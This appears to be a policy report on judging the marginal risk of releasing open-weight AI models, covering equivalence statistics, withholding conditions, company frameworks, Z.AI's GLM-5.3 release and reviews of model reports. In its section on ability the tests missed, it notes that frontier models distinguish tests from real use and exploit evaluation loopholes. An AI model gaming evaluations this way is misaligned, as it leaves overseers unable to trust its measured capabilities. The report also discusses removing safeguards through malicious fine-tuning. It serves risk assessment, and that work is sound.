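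The margin also needs a justification. The translation researchers chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the scores. That is reasonable for translation quality, but the margin for a dangerous ability should depend on how many more correct answers would noticeably help the attacker in the threat model. A developer that calls a difference "small" has already assumed such a number, even though nobody can know it precisely.

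Few developers state in advance the margin within which they would count two results as equivalent, judging by a related field. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a smaller, cheaper version) was equivalent to the original. None stated a margin in advance, and five gave too little information for a reader to check them numerically. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The sample is small and none of the claims concerned danger, but marginal-risk assessments face the same statistical problem.

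### Getting more from the same questions

If both models answered the same 52 questions, the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose they both got the same 11 right, and each also got five that the other missed. Only the ten questions on which they disagree add noise to the comparison. When the totals are equal, the standard error of the difference is:

√(share of questions on which the models disagree ÷ number of questions)

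This gives √(0.19 ÷ 52), or about 6 points, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 12 points instead of 18. The narrower interval requires no extra testing, but outsiders can check it only if they can see the results for each question.

Running the test several times also helps, because a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a programming test with 164 questions. With one run and no pairing, a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

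Repeated runs can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. A hundred runs of five hacking puzzles give evidence about only five puzzles. The developer also shouldn't count repeated answers as new questions, or treat several questions about one text as independent. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by ignoring this grouping. A test with several questions about each laboratory procedure could have the same problem.

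A developer can work out in advance how many questions it needs. Singh uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test when the models really are equal:

questions needed = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × share of disagreement) ÷ margin²

With 19% disagreement and a margin of 5 percentage points, reliably establishing equivalence takes roughly 480 questions. Halving the margin quadruples that number. SecureBio's virology test had 101 questions, so with one run per model and the same disagreement, it could reliably establish equivalence only to within about 11 points.

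Models with equal totals can also differ in ways that matter for marginal risk. Singh found 145 comparisons in which two models had the same score, and in 128 of them the models had answered different questions correctly. In the example, the new model solves five problems that the old one can't, and an attacker can use both models. Some of the five may be luck, since a model's answers vary between runs, but repeated runs would show which ones it solves consistently. A developer comes closer to measuring marginal risk by listing what its model can do that existing models can't than by comparing averages.

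### Ability that the test missed

Weak elicitation mostly leads testers to underestimate a model, because the model can usually do at least as much as they got it to do. A "plus or minus" range is therefore the wrong way to report this error. Tse and colleagues note that standard tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound.

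A good assessment gives the model's score at each level of effort: as released, with refusals removed, with better tools, and after specialist training. If the last step added ten points, further work might add more. If it added nothing, the final score is more believable, although a method nobody tried could still raise it. The developer should report the same steps for the comparators where it can.

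Marking errors can be bigger than either problem. Singh re-marked a model's responses to a mathematics test, changing only the rule for picking out the final answer, and the score rose from 23% to 57%. Reading a sample of the failed answers would probably reveal such a mistake, but a confidence interval would not. Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer should also say whether it looked for signs of this.

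### What other people do with the model later

The developer of an open-weight model has to assess a range of versions, since others can fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with another. Some precautions also have known workarounds. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences, but it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore give the model relevant documents during testing, using a harmless subject in place of the dangerous one.

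Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of the risk remaining after safeguards are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, and that developers should reflect this uncertainty when reporting them. No one can calculate a 95% interval for the effect of tools that don't exist yet, but a developer can write, for example, that its conclusion holds for the tools available in October 2026 and that it would reconsider if a modified version of the model passed a particular test.

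The developer can also say how it will look for such a version. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and studying how people misuse comparable closed models. These methods give only a partial view, so a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred.

### From a test score to a probability of harm

Even a perfectly measured score is not a risk. In the hospital example, the expected harm is:

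gangs that try × success rate × cost of a successful attack

A hacking test gives only indirect evidence about the success rate. The earlier calculation used 250 gangs and a 6% success rate. Suppose the developer admits that the true figures could be from 200 to 300 gangs and from 5% to 7%. The expected harm with the release is then between $20 million and $42 million a year. Since the harm without it is $20 million, the marginal risk could be from zero to $22 million a year.

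Varying only the number of gangs changes the result by $12 million, and varying only the success rate changes it by $10 million. A better hacking test would not reduce the larger uncertainty, which is about the number of gangs.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies similar reasoning to biology, using historical cases, expert judgement and how often comparable events have happened. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also has a significant effect in a study of an attack's operational side. The annual probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. A reader who thinks two million is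 too high can use a lower figure and recalculate the expected deaths.

To connect such a risk model to test results, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking experts to estimate each quantity at several levels of benchmark performance. The experts give a best guess and an interval each time, and the analyst interpolates between those levels. The analyst can then turn a new AI model's benchmark score into a risk estimate, but the link between the two is still expert opinion.

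### What experts expected about biology

The largest study of such opinions is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if language models reached particular abilities or if governments and companies took particular precautions.

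| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure in the last row assumes safeguards that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, included a requirement to keep frontier models' weights closed. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't cite that figure in its favour.

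The 1.5% can't serve as an estimate of one model's marginal risk either. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine that AI has advanced quickly in other ways, and the higher probability would reflect those advances too. The question also didn't separate what one more release would add from what existing models had already made possible.

Most of the experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress. They expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

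They then made the opposite mistake about practical help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40%, and the superforecasters predicted 16%.

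This survey also suggests that laboratory uplift relates only loosely to harm. The forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. An outbreak needs more than laboratory success, and some of the risk has nothing to do with AI.

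The forecasters disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's answers. They may have learned something, but people also tend to move towards the group, so agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

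### Are numerical estimates false precision?

With disagreement this wide, a figure such as 0.3% can look more like a measurement than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem. Different groups of human experts give different estimates, so even these are an uncertain standard for judging other methods. The workshop participants also left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

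The best argument for numbers is that they can be checked against results. We can tell that the forecasters overestimated the 2025 models in the laboratory because they gave a figure, 27%. If they had predicted "moderate uplift", it might still be unclear whether they were right. Numbers also let readers find the assumption they disagree with, as in the hospital calculation. A developer that publishes its weights has already judged the risk small enough to do so, whether or not it gives a figure.

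The objection is convincing when a developer publishes only a median, but much less so when it publishes a range with its assumptions. A rater shouldn't demand a probability of catastrophe from every developer, but can reasonably expect intervals for whatever the developer measured and rough ranges for whatever it guessed. If the release would be unacceptable at the top of a range, the developer should explain why it went ahead anyway, and the explanation should do more than point to the middle of the range.

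### Signs of weak reporting

According to *evalci* (2026), researchers have mostly treated evaluation results as exact measurements and reported single scores without error bars. If the document gives the number of questions, a rater can work out a rough interval with the formula above. If it doesn't, the score is nearly useless for a close comparison. Published error bars also need checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

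Adjectives such as "comparable", "minimal" and "modest" are fine as summaries of a number the reader can see. When they replace an interval, the reader can't tell whether "comparable" means a gap of 2 points or 18.

*Limitations missing from the conclusion.* Wallace and colleagues listed the limits of their gpt-oss tests and said which way some of them would bias the comparison, which is more useful than a general warning that evaluations are imperfect. A rater can check whether the final claim accounts for each limitation. If a developer admits that it used 52 questions and couldn't fully elicit its model, it needs further evidence before it can call the marginal risk "negligible". With the paired results above, it could write: "In our tests, the new model was probably no more than 12 points better than the existing one. Stronger elicitation could widen that gap, and we don't know how much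 a gap of that size would help an attacker."

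## Checking the conditions for withholding the weights

A developer that admits its model could be 12 points better than anything people can already download still has to decide whether to publish it. The developer can settle part of that decision in advance by setting a withholding condition, which is a result or circumstance that would lead it to keep the weights private.

### What makes a condition testable

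"We will release our models responsibly" is not a withholding condition, because no test result could contradict it. A testable condition has five parts. This invented example uses a hacking test scored out of 100.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Score on 500 unpublished hacking tasks, after the developer has removed the refusals and trained the model further, as an attacker might |
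| Threshold | The top of the 95% interval is above 60 |
| Date set | 1 March, a month before testing starts |
| Who decides | A safety committee, which also sends the scores to an outside evaluator |
| What happens next | The developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a monitored API |

The measurement has to specify how the model's capabilities are elicited. Otherwise the developer could stay below the threshold by testing a version that refuses everything. Comparing the top of the confidence interval with the threshold also removes the advantage of a short test, because asking fewer questions widens the interval and makes its top more likely to cross the threshold.

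The date of the threshold matters because a developer that sets it after seeing the results can put it just above the model's score. A developer that doesn't want to publish a threshold for biology could give it to an outside evaluator before testing. Otherwise, outsiders can't check a private threshold, such as the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

A rater should also find out whether the people named as deciding can stop a release or only advise against it.

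Withholding the weights can mean a delay, restricted access or no release at all. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time, for example to fix software flaws or retrain the model. Restricted access through an API is reversible, because the developer can close accounts. Letting approved users download the weights is less reversible, because any of them could leak a copy.

### What Meta and OpenAI have written

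Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, from 2025, covers catastrophic outcomes that could arise directly from developing or releasing its most advanced models. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards one of the catastrophic threat scenarios it lists. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk.

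The word "uniquely" makes the condition for stopping development depend on marginal risk. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, no later model could uniquely enable it, however dangerous that model was.

The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This is stricter, because a second dangerous model can contribute substantially even if the first one already does. But people could disagree about what is substantial, so a rater should look in the release document for the score Meta had in mind. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta commits to a set list of measures. For an open-weight release, the rater should check that the mitigations Meta counted would still work after someone downloads the model.

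Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year. That is slow for open weights, given that UK AISI found open models matching the hacking ability of frontier closed models in four to seven months.

These clauses have become more relevant to open release. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Meta wanted to make sure open versions of its next models didn't add new levels of safety risk. In August, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. The aim Axios described doesn't specify the models for comparison or what counts as a new level of risk, so it isn't as strict a marginal condition as it sounds. It also comes from unnamed sources and isn't a commitment by Meta.

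For gpt-oss, OpenAI's closest equivalent to a withholding condition was the High level in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. Most safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so a High rating should in practice have kept them private.

Wallace and colleagues don't spell out the conditions for withholding the weights. They describe the release decision as a holistic process that takes in test results, threat models and available safeguards. They say that because OpenAI could do so little after publishing the weights, it put more emphasis on harm *relative to existing technology* than in its earlier releases. That is an odd conclusion, because being unable to undo a release is a reason for caution, while a comparison with equally dangerous rivals can make the release easier to justify.

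The Preparedness Framework also has a clause about other developers. If a rival releases a system at High or above without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- confirms that the rival has really done this;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- remains more protective than the rival.

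These are useful limits on the argument that someone else has already done it. The last limit would be hard to meet with open weights. Once both companies have published their weights, neither can monitor or ban anyone, so OpenAI's model could be more protective only through something built into the weights. OpenAI took a precaution of this kind when it cut back the biology data in gpt-oss, but it made no substantial difference.

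### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues link risk levels to release decisions more directly. Their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others might retrain to cause harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and monitors the effects as far as it can |
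| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and the hosting sites | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers an API while it evaluates publishing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The red lines come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If a developer discovers after releasing a model that it belongs in the red zone, hosting sites and other organisations have to deal with the consequences.

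The green zone applies the right standard, since it judges a model by what others could turn it into. The boundaries between the zones are harder to test. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society with good defences but not in one without them. Published weights are available in both, so a cautious developer would base its judgement on the less prepared society. It should also write down its view of all four factors before it sees the results.

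Under the framework, models well below the best closed ones need only lighter checks, namely simplified evaluation and self-governance by companies and developers. Models that match the best closed ones need standardised tests and shared safety guidance. Models that surpass them need the most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

A model can fall into more than one of these groups. Z.AI's scores in *GLM-5.3*, its model card for the model of that name, are an example:

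| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher than the closed models on CyberGym, though the lead could be due to chance, and far lower on ExploitBench. The developer needs to decide in advance which test counts, based on the threat model. If most attackers fail because they can't turn a flaw into a working attack, ExploitBench is the better guide. If the threat model doesn't favor either test, it is safer to use the one whose result would lead to more scrutiny.

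### Z.AI's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. It planned to publish them in two weeks, after testing and strengthening its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.AI had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Only the training is part of the model people download. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

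According to noze's article *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, about three days early. Z.AI wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. The card gives benchmark scores and explains in some detail how Z.AI ran the tests, but it doesn't report what the safety evaluation found or what Z.AI changed during the delay. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the same as in the announcement, so there is no sign that Z.AI made the model less capable before publishing it.

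Neither Axios' report of the announcement nor the model card mentions a result that would have stopped the release. Z.AI promised to finish its safety assessment before publishing, but that didn't commit it to withholding the model if it failed. It also announced a release date before the assessment was over. On this evidence, a rater should credit Z.AI with delaying the release, but not with setting a condition for withholding the weights.

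Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example of choosing the right channel, and write that Z.AI published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Z.AI's statement of 14 August, which came out eleven days before the weights and so can show only what Z.AI planned. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so it is partly describing its own conduct.

The delay still deserves some credit. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told reporters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. Axios reports that Z.AI also opened a site listing more than 2,400 security flaws found by its models, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. If the maintainers of the affected software used the eleven days to fix the worst flaws, the delay reduced the harm. A rater would want to know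 how many they fixed, and eleven days is far less than the months of warning that defenders usually get.

People disagreed about how dangerous the release was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He runs a competitor, so he isn't neutral. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the danger may be overstated. It points out that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

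That result is reassuring about Kimi K3, which scored 32.2 on ExploitBench, but much less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4. It is too late to withhold GLM-5.3, because its Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions.

### How seven small steps cross a danger line

Even a precise withholding condition can fail if it is purely marginal. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40 on a dangerous task, and that experts consider anything above 60 unacceptable. Every developer follows the same rule, which is to publish only if its model is no more than 3 points better than the best one already available. After *n* releases that each use the full allowance, the best score is:

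40 + 3*n*

The sixth release scores 58 and the seventh scores 61. Nobody has broken the rule, and if each release came from a different company, nobody has released twice. A stricter allowance only postpones the problem. With a limit of 1 point per release, the twenty-first release exceeds the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues and the International AI Safety Report 2026 both warn that the total risk can become unacceptable even if every developer is right that its own model adds little.

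Noisy tests make the problem worse. In the earlier example with 52 paired questions, a model had to lead by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If developers may publish whenever they find "no significant difference", two successive models that each score 11 points above the previous best can raise the best score from 40 to 62.

Actual gains from one open model to the next can also be large. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by about 8 points, according to CAISI, and by Z.AI's own figures GLM-5.3 was another 22 points ahead a month later. A marginal-risk test that allowed a lead of only 3 points over other open models would have blocked the release of both Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3's weights. Neither release would have been blocked if the test had used the best closed models as the baseline, because those were still more than 20 points ahead.

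A defender of marginal tests could answer that blocking the seventh release achieves little, because people can already download a model that scores 58 and an attacker will hardly notice 3 more points. This argument is equally true of each of the seven releases considered alone, so a rule that accepts it every time puts no limit on how far scores can rise.

### Adding an absolute limit

The simplest remedy is to require a model to pass both tests. It must be no more than 3 points better than what is available, and it must score no more than 60. The seventh release then fails. If retraining by others could add 5 points, the limit for an open-weight model should be 55, so the fifth release would just pass and the sixth would fail. Tse and colleagues support a lower limit for open models for much the same reason.

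Under an absolute limit, a company must withhold a model that scores 61 even if a less careful company has already published one that scores 65. Withholding the weaker model would prevent almost no harm, because people can already download the better one.

But an automatic exception would be worse. An absolute limit is most useful before anyone has crossed it, and an automatic exception would give every company a reason to wait for someone else to cross it first. OpenAI's clause on rivals suggests a compromise, which is to allow an exception only if the developer announces it and shows that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. For open weights, the developer should also test whether its model is cheaper or easier to run than the one already available, since that could attract new attackers.

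Setting the limit at 60 is a judgement, because the estimates linking test scores to harm are very uncertain and nobody knows that a score of 60 is dangerous and 59 isn't. This uncertainty is a reason to set the limit cautiously and explain it, but it doesn't favour a purely marginal rule, since the 3-point allowance is also a judgement.

A developer that can't defend a particular danger line could instead keep the baseline fixed, by promising not to publish any model that scores more than 10 points above the best open model on a set date. If that model scored 40, the first three releases would pass and the fourth, at 52, would fail. The developer would then have to justify the whole 12-point rise, not just the last 3 points.

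### Reviewing the limit

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. A review can reveal a gradual rise that no single assessment would show, and it can account for better defences. For instance, if hospitals become much harder to attack, a hacking score that once indicated danger may no longer do so.

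A developer can also use the same review to raise the limit for bad reasons. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time as the community finds and deals with threats. But a developer whose new model scores 61 has an incentive to raise the limit to 65. A rater should therefore check that the developer finished its review before testing the model, and that any higher limit is based on evidence of better defences, not just on improvements in other models.

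Reviews also need a trigger other than a fixed date. An annual review in January would have left the 30-point rise on ExploitBench between June and August unexamined for months. A developer could instead promise a review whenever the best open model's score has risen by 10 points since the last review.

### Weighing the benefits

A release decision also depends on the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let outsiders audit a model, give safety researchers access to its internal workings, and allow organisations to keep sensitive data on their own computers. People can also adapt the models to languages that commercial developers neglect. The framework cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

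Defence is the benefit most directly relevant to misuse. Z.AI argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". Hugging Face had used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents, which is good evidence that an open model can help defenders.

It is weaker evidence for releasing GLM-5.3, because defenders already had GLM-5.2. A developer that counts only the extra help a new model gives attackers should also count only the extra help it gives defenders.

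In the hospital example, the new release raised expected harm from $20 million to $30 million a year, with 250 gangs succeeding 6% of the time. Suppose hospitals also use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, and this lowers the gangs' success rate to 5.5%. Expected harm is then $27.5 million, so the release still adds $7.5 million. The success rate would have to fall to 4% for the release to add no expected harm. A developer that claims its model favours defenders should give some reason to expect an effect large enough to offset the added harm. It should also allow for timing, since a gang can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to update its systems.

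Other benefits are harder to weigh against the harm because there is no agreed way to compare, for example, a useful translation tool with a small increase in the risk of an epidemic. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer can still show its reasoning by stating who benefits, how much, and who bears the risk.

The assessment should also explain why the people it expects to benefit need the weights. Tse and colleagues note that staged release and structured access keep many of the benefits of openness. Vetted security teams, for example, could use GLM-5.3 before Z.AI published it. But someone who works offline or can't send patient records to another company's servers needs a copy of the model. The case for full release depends on users like these, and a rater should give the developer less credit for benefits that restricted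 access would also provide.

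## What reviews of release documents have found

Few developers publish enough for a rater to do all the checks described so far. Three groups of researchers have graded published documents against lists of criteria. One group covered seven studies of misuse, another covered the testing of 37 families of open-weight models, and the third covered the reports on three closed models. The criteria and documents differ too much for results to be compared across the reviews.

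### Seven studies of misuse

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven common misuses of open models, from scam emails to biological weapons. A study qualified if it analysed the misuse and discussed openness, even if it didn't compare open models with anything else. The researchers then marked whether each study addressed their six steps for assessing marginal risk clearly, partly or not at all, and gave a short written reason for every mark.

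| Step | Clearly addressed | Partly addressed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The most common omissions were evidence of marginal risk and a discussion of uncertainty, each missing from four of the seven studies. The study of child sexual abuse material got full marks on every step. No other study clearly addressed existing risk, existing defences, marginal risk or ease of defence.

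The disinformation study was careful but got no credit for marginal risk. It gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, and it stated its assumptions about who would use them and what it would cost to avoid monitoring. But it didn't examine whether propagandists wanted more text or whether the text would influence anyone. Kapoor and colleagues think that distributing propaganda, which involves maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderation, probably costs much more than writing it, in which case cheaper writing would change little.

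The study of scam emails had a similar gap. It explained how unskilled criminals could have a model write personalised messages, but not how open models would help those messages get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that a missing step doesn't make a study wrong, only insufficient by itself to show that open models increase the risk. They graded just one study per misuse, so another choice might have scored better. Some of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That gives readers a reason to check the marks, which is fairly easy because the paper explains them.

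These studies examined how people could misuse open models, whereas a developer's assessment usually argues that a release adds little risk. That argument also needs a comparison with existing tools. Without one, neither a study of scams nor a developer's assessment has shown whether an open model makes scams worse.

### 37 families of open-weight models

In the RAND review, Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" instead, with four criteria (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 model families they checked, all released from 2025 to April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

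This is a poor result for open-weight developers as a group, but it doesn't show how many marginal-risk assessments are missing. The researchers' summary doesn't define the four criteria or name the family that met them all. A rater therefore shouldn't use the headline figure as evidence that a particular developer failed to compare its model with existing ones.

Stephen Casper, one of the RAND paper's four authors, also worked on a smaller review that does name the models. Casper and colleagues started with the ten organisations whose models had the most Hugging Face downloads by mid-October 2025, counting only organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year. They read the documents for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model and recorded how much the developer had written about five kinds of safeguard.

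| Safeguard | Developers that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Keeping unsafe material out of the training data | 6 |
| Testing the model after tampering, such as malicious fine-tuning | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

Of the ten developers, only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The other nine included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Readers of their documents can't tell how capable those models become once someone removes the refusals, so they can't compare the models' worst cases.

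The nine have a partial excuse, because evaluators have no standard procedure for tampering tests and trying every possible attack would cost far too much. But a large company could at least have tried a basic fine-tuning attack. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could be harder.

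The researchers also read the documents for image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. Only the documents for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned any of the five safeguards, and both mentioned only the training data. These omissions may matter more than those for text models, because Kapoor and colleagues had already found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of people made without their consent.

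Casper and colleagues recorded the length of each description, from a few sentences to a dedicated paper, but didn't judge its quality, and they say that their table is not a scorecard. In the gpt-oss entry, for example, OpenAI gets credit for a paragraph on filtering its training data, although the company found in its own tests that the filtering had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

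The results are also a year old. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 didn't mention staged release, but in August 2026 the company gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

### Three closed models

The most detailed of the three gradings covers no open-weight models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a standard that all three had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published those reports before the standard existed.

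The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. The results are therefore probably better than average for that period.

STREAM's 28 criteria cover:

- the threat that a test is relevant to;
- how the developer built and graded the test;
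- elicitation;
- the model's performance;
- the baseline, such as human experts' scores;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which is probably why the paper gives its overall result out of 23.

For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the marks and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one person did the initial marking for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies' safety teams could object before the marks became final. A company that withheld a detail for security reasons could still get credit if an outside party had vouched for it.

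| What the researchers marked | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| Best mark for each criterion in any report | 16 of 23, including 8 fully satisfied |
| o3: finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| o3: long written answers about biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4: highest count for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: highest count for any test | 5 of 19 |

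The totals vary because not every criterion applies to every test. The 16 of 23 in the top row combines the best parts of three reports, so any one of them would score much lower. For SecureBio's virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A company could improve its report considerably by including the kinds of information its competitors already publish.

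No report even partly met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

The last two omissions are the most serious for anyone judging marginal risk. Anthropic came closest to stating which results would have changed its conclusion. It published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how results from several tests would combine. Reed and colleagues would accept, instead of a binding rule, a published list, set in advance, of results that would suggest a higher risk than the developer expected.

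### A tie that disappeared

One example in the STREAM comparison shows how a missing detail can hide marginal risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

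A developer that relied on the easier version could have claimed that o3 added nothing to what o1 could already do in virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version might have been too close to their limit to separate the two models. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, but OpenAI could have explained how its choice of format might affect the result, as it did for ProtocolQA.

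Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not how much the difference mattered. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is a little unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the test.

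An open-weight developer could satisfy all of STREAM's criteria on baselines without testing any existing model. The criteria can be met with human scores, or with another point of comparison if the developer explains why human scores would be unsuitable or impractical to collect. STREAM also doesn't cover uplift trials. A high STREAM score therefore means readers can understand and check the tests, but the developer may still have said nothing about how much risk its release adds.

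### What the scorecards reward

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. One indicator covers whether people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In July 2025, the institute reported that DeepSeek and Meta had both released the weights of frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. In November, it reported that Z.AI had done the same with GLM-4.6. It also noted that Alibaba's open Qwen3 models were not frontier models.

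Whether a model is at the frontier is a rough proxy for marginal risk, since a model well behind the leaders is less likely to add much risk. But developers get no credit in any of these entries for a marginal-risk analysis. On this indicator, a developer that carefully compared its model with existing ones would look the same as one that published nothing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down for making a marginal-risk argument. But a grader could give credit for measuring how much risk a release adds without accepting a small increase as a sufficient reason to release the model.

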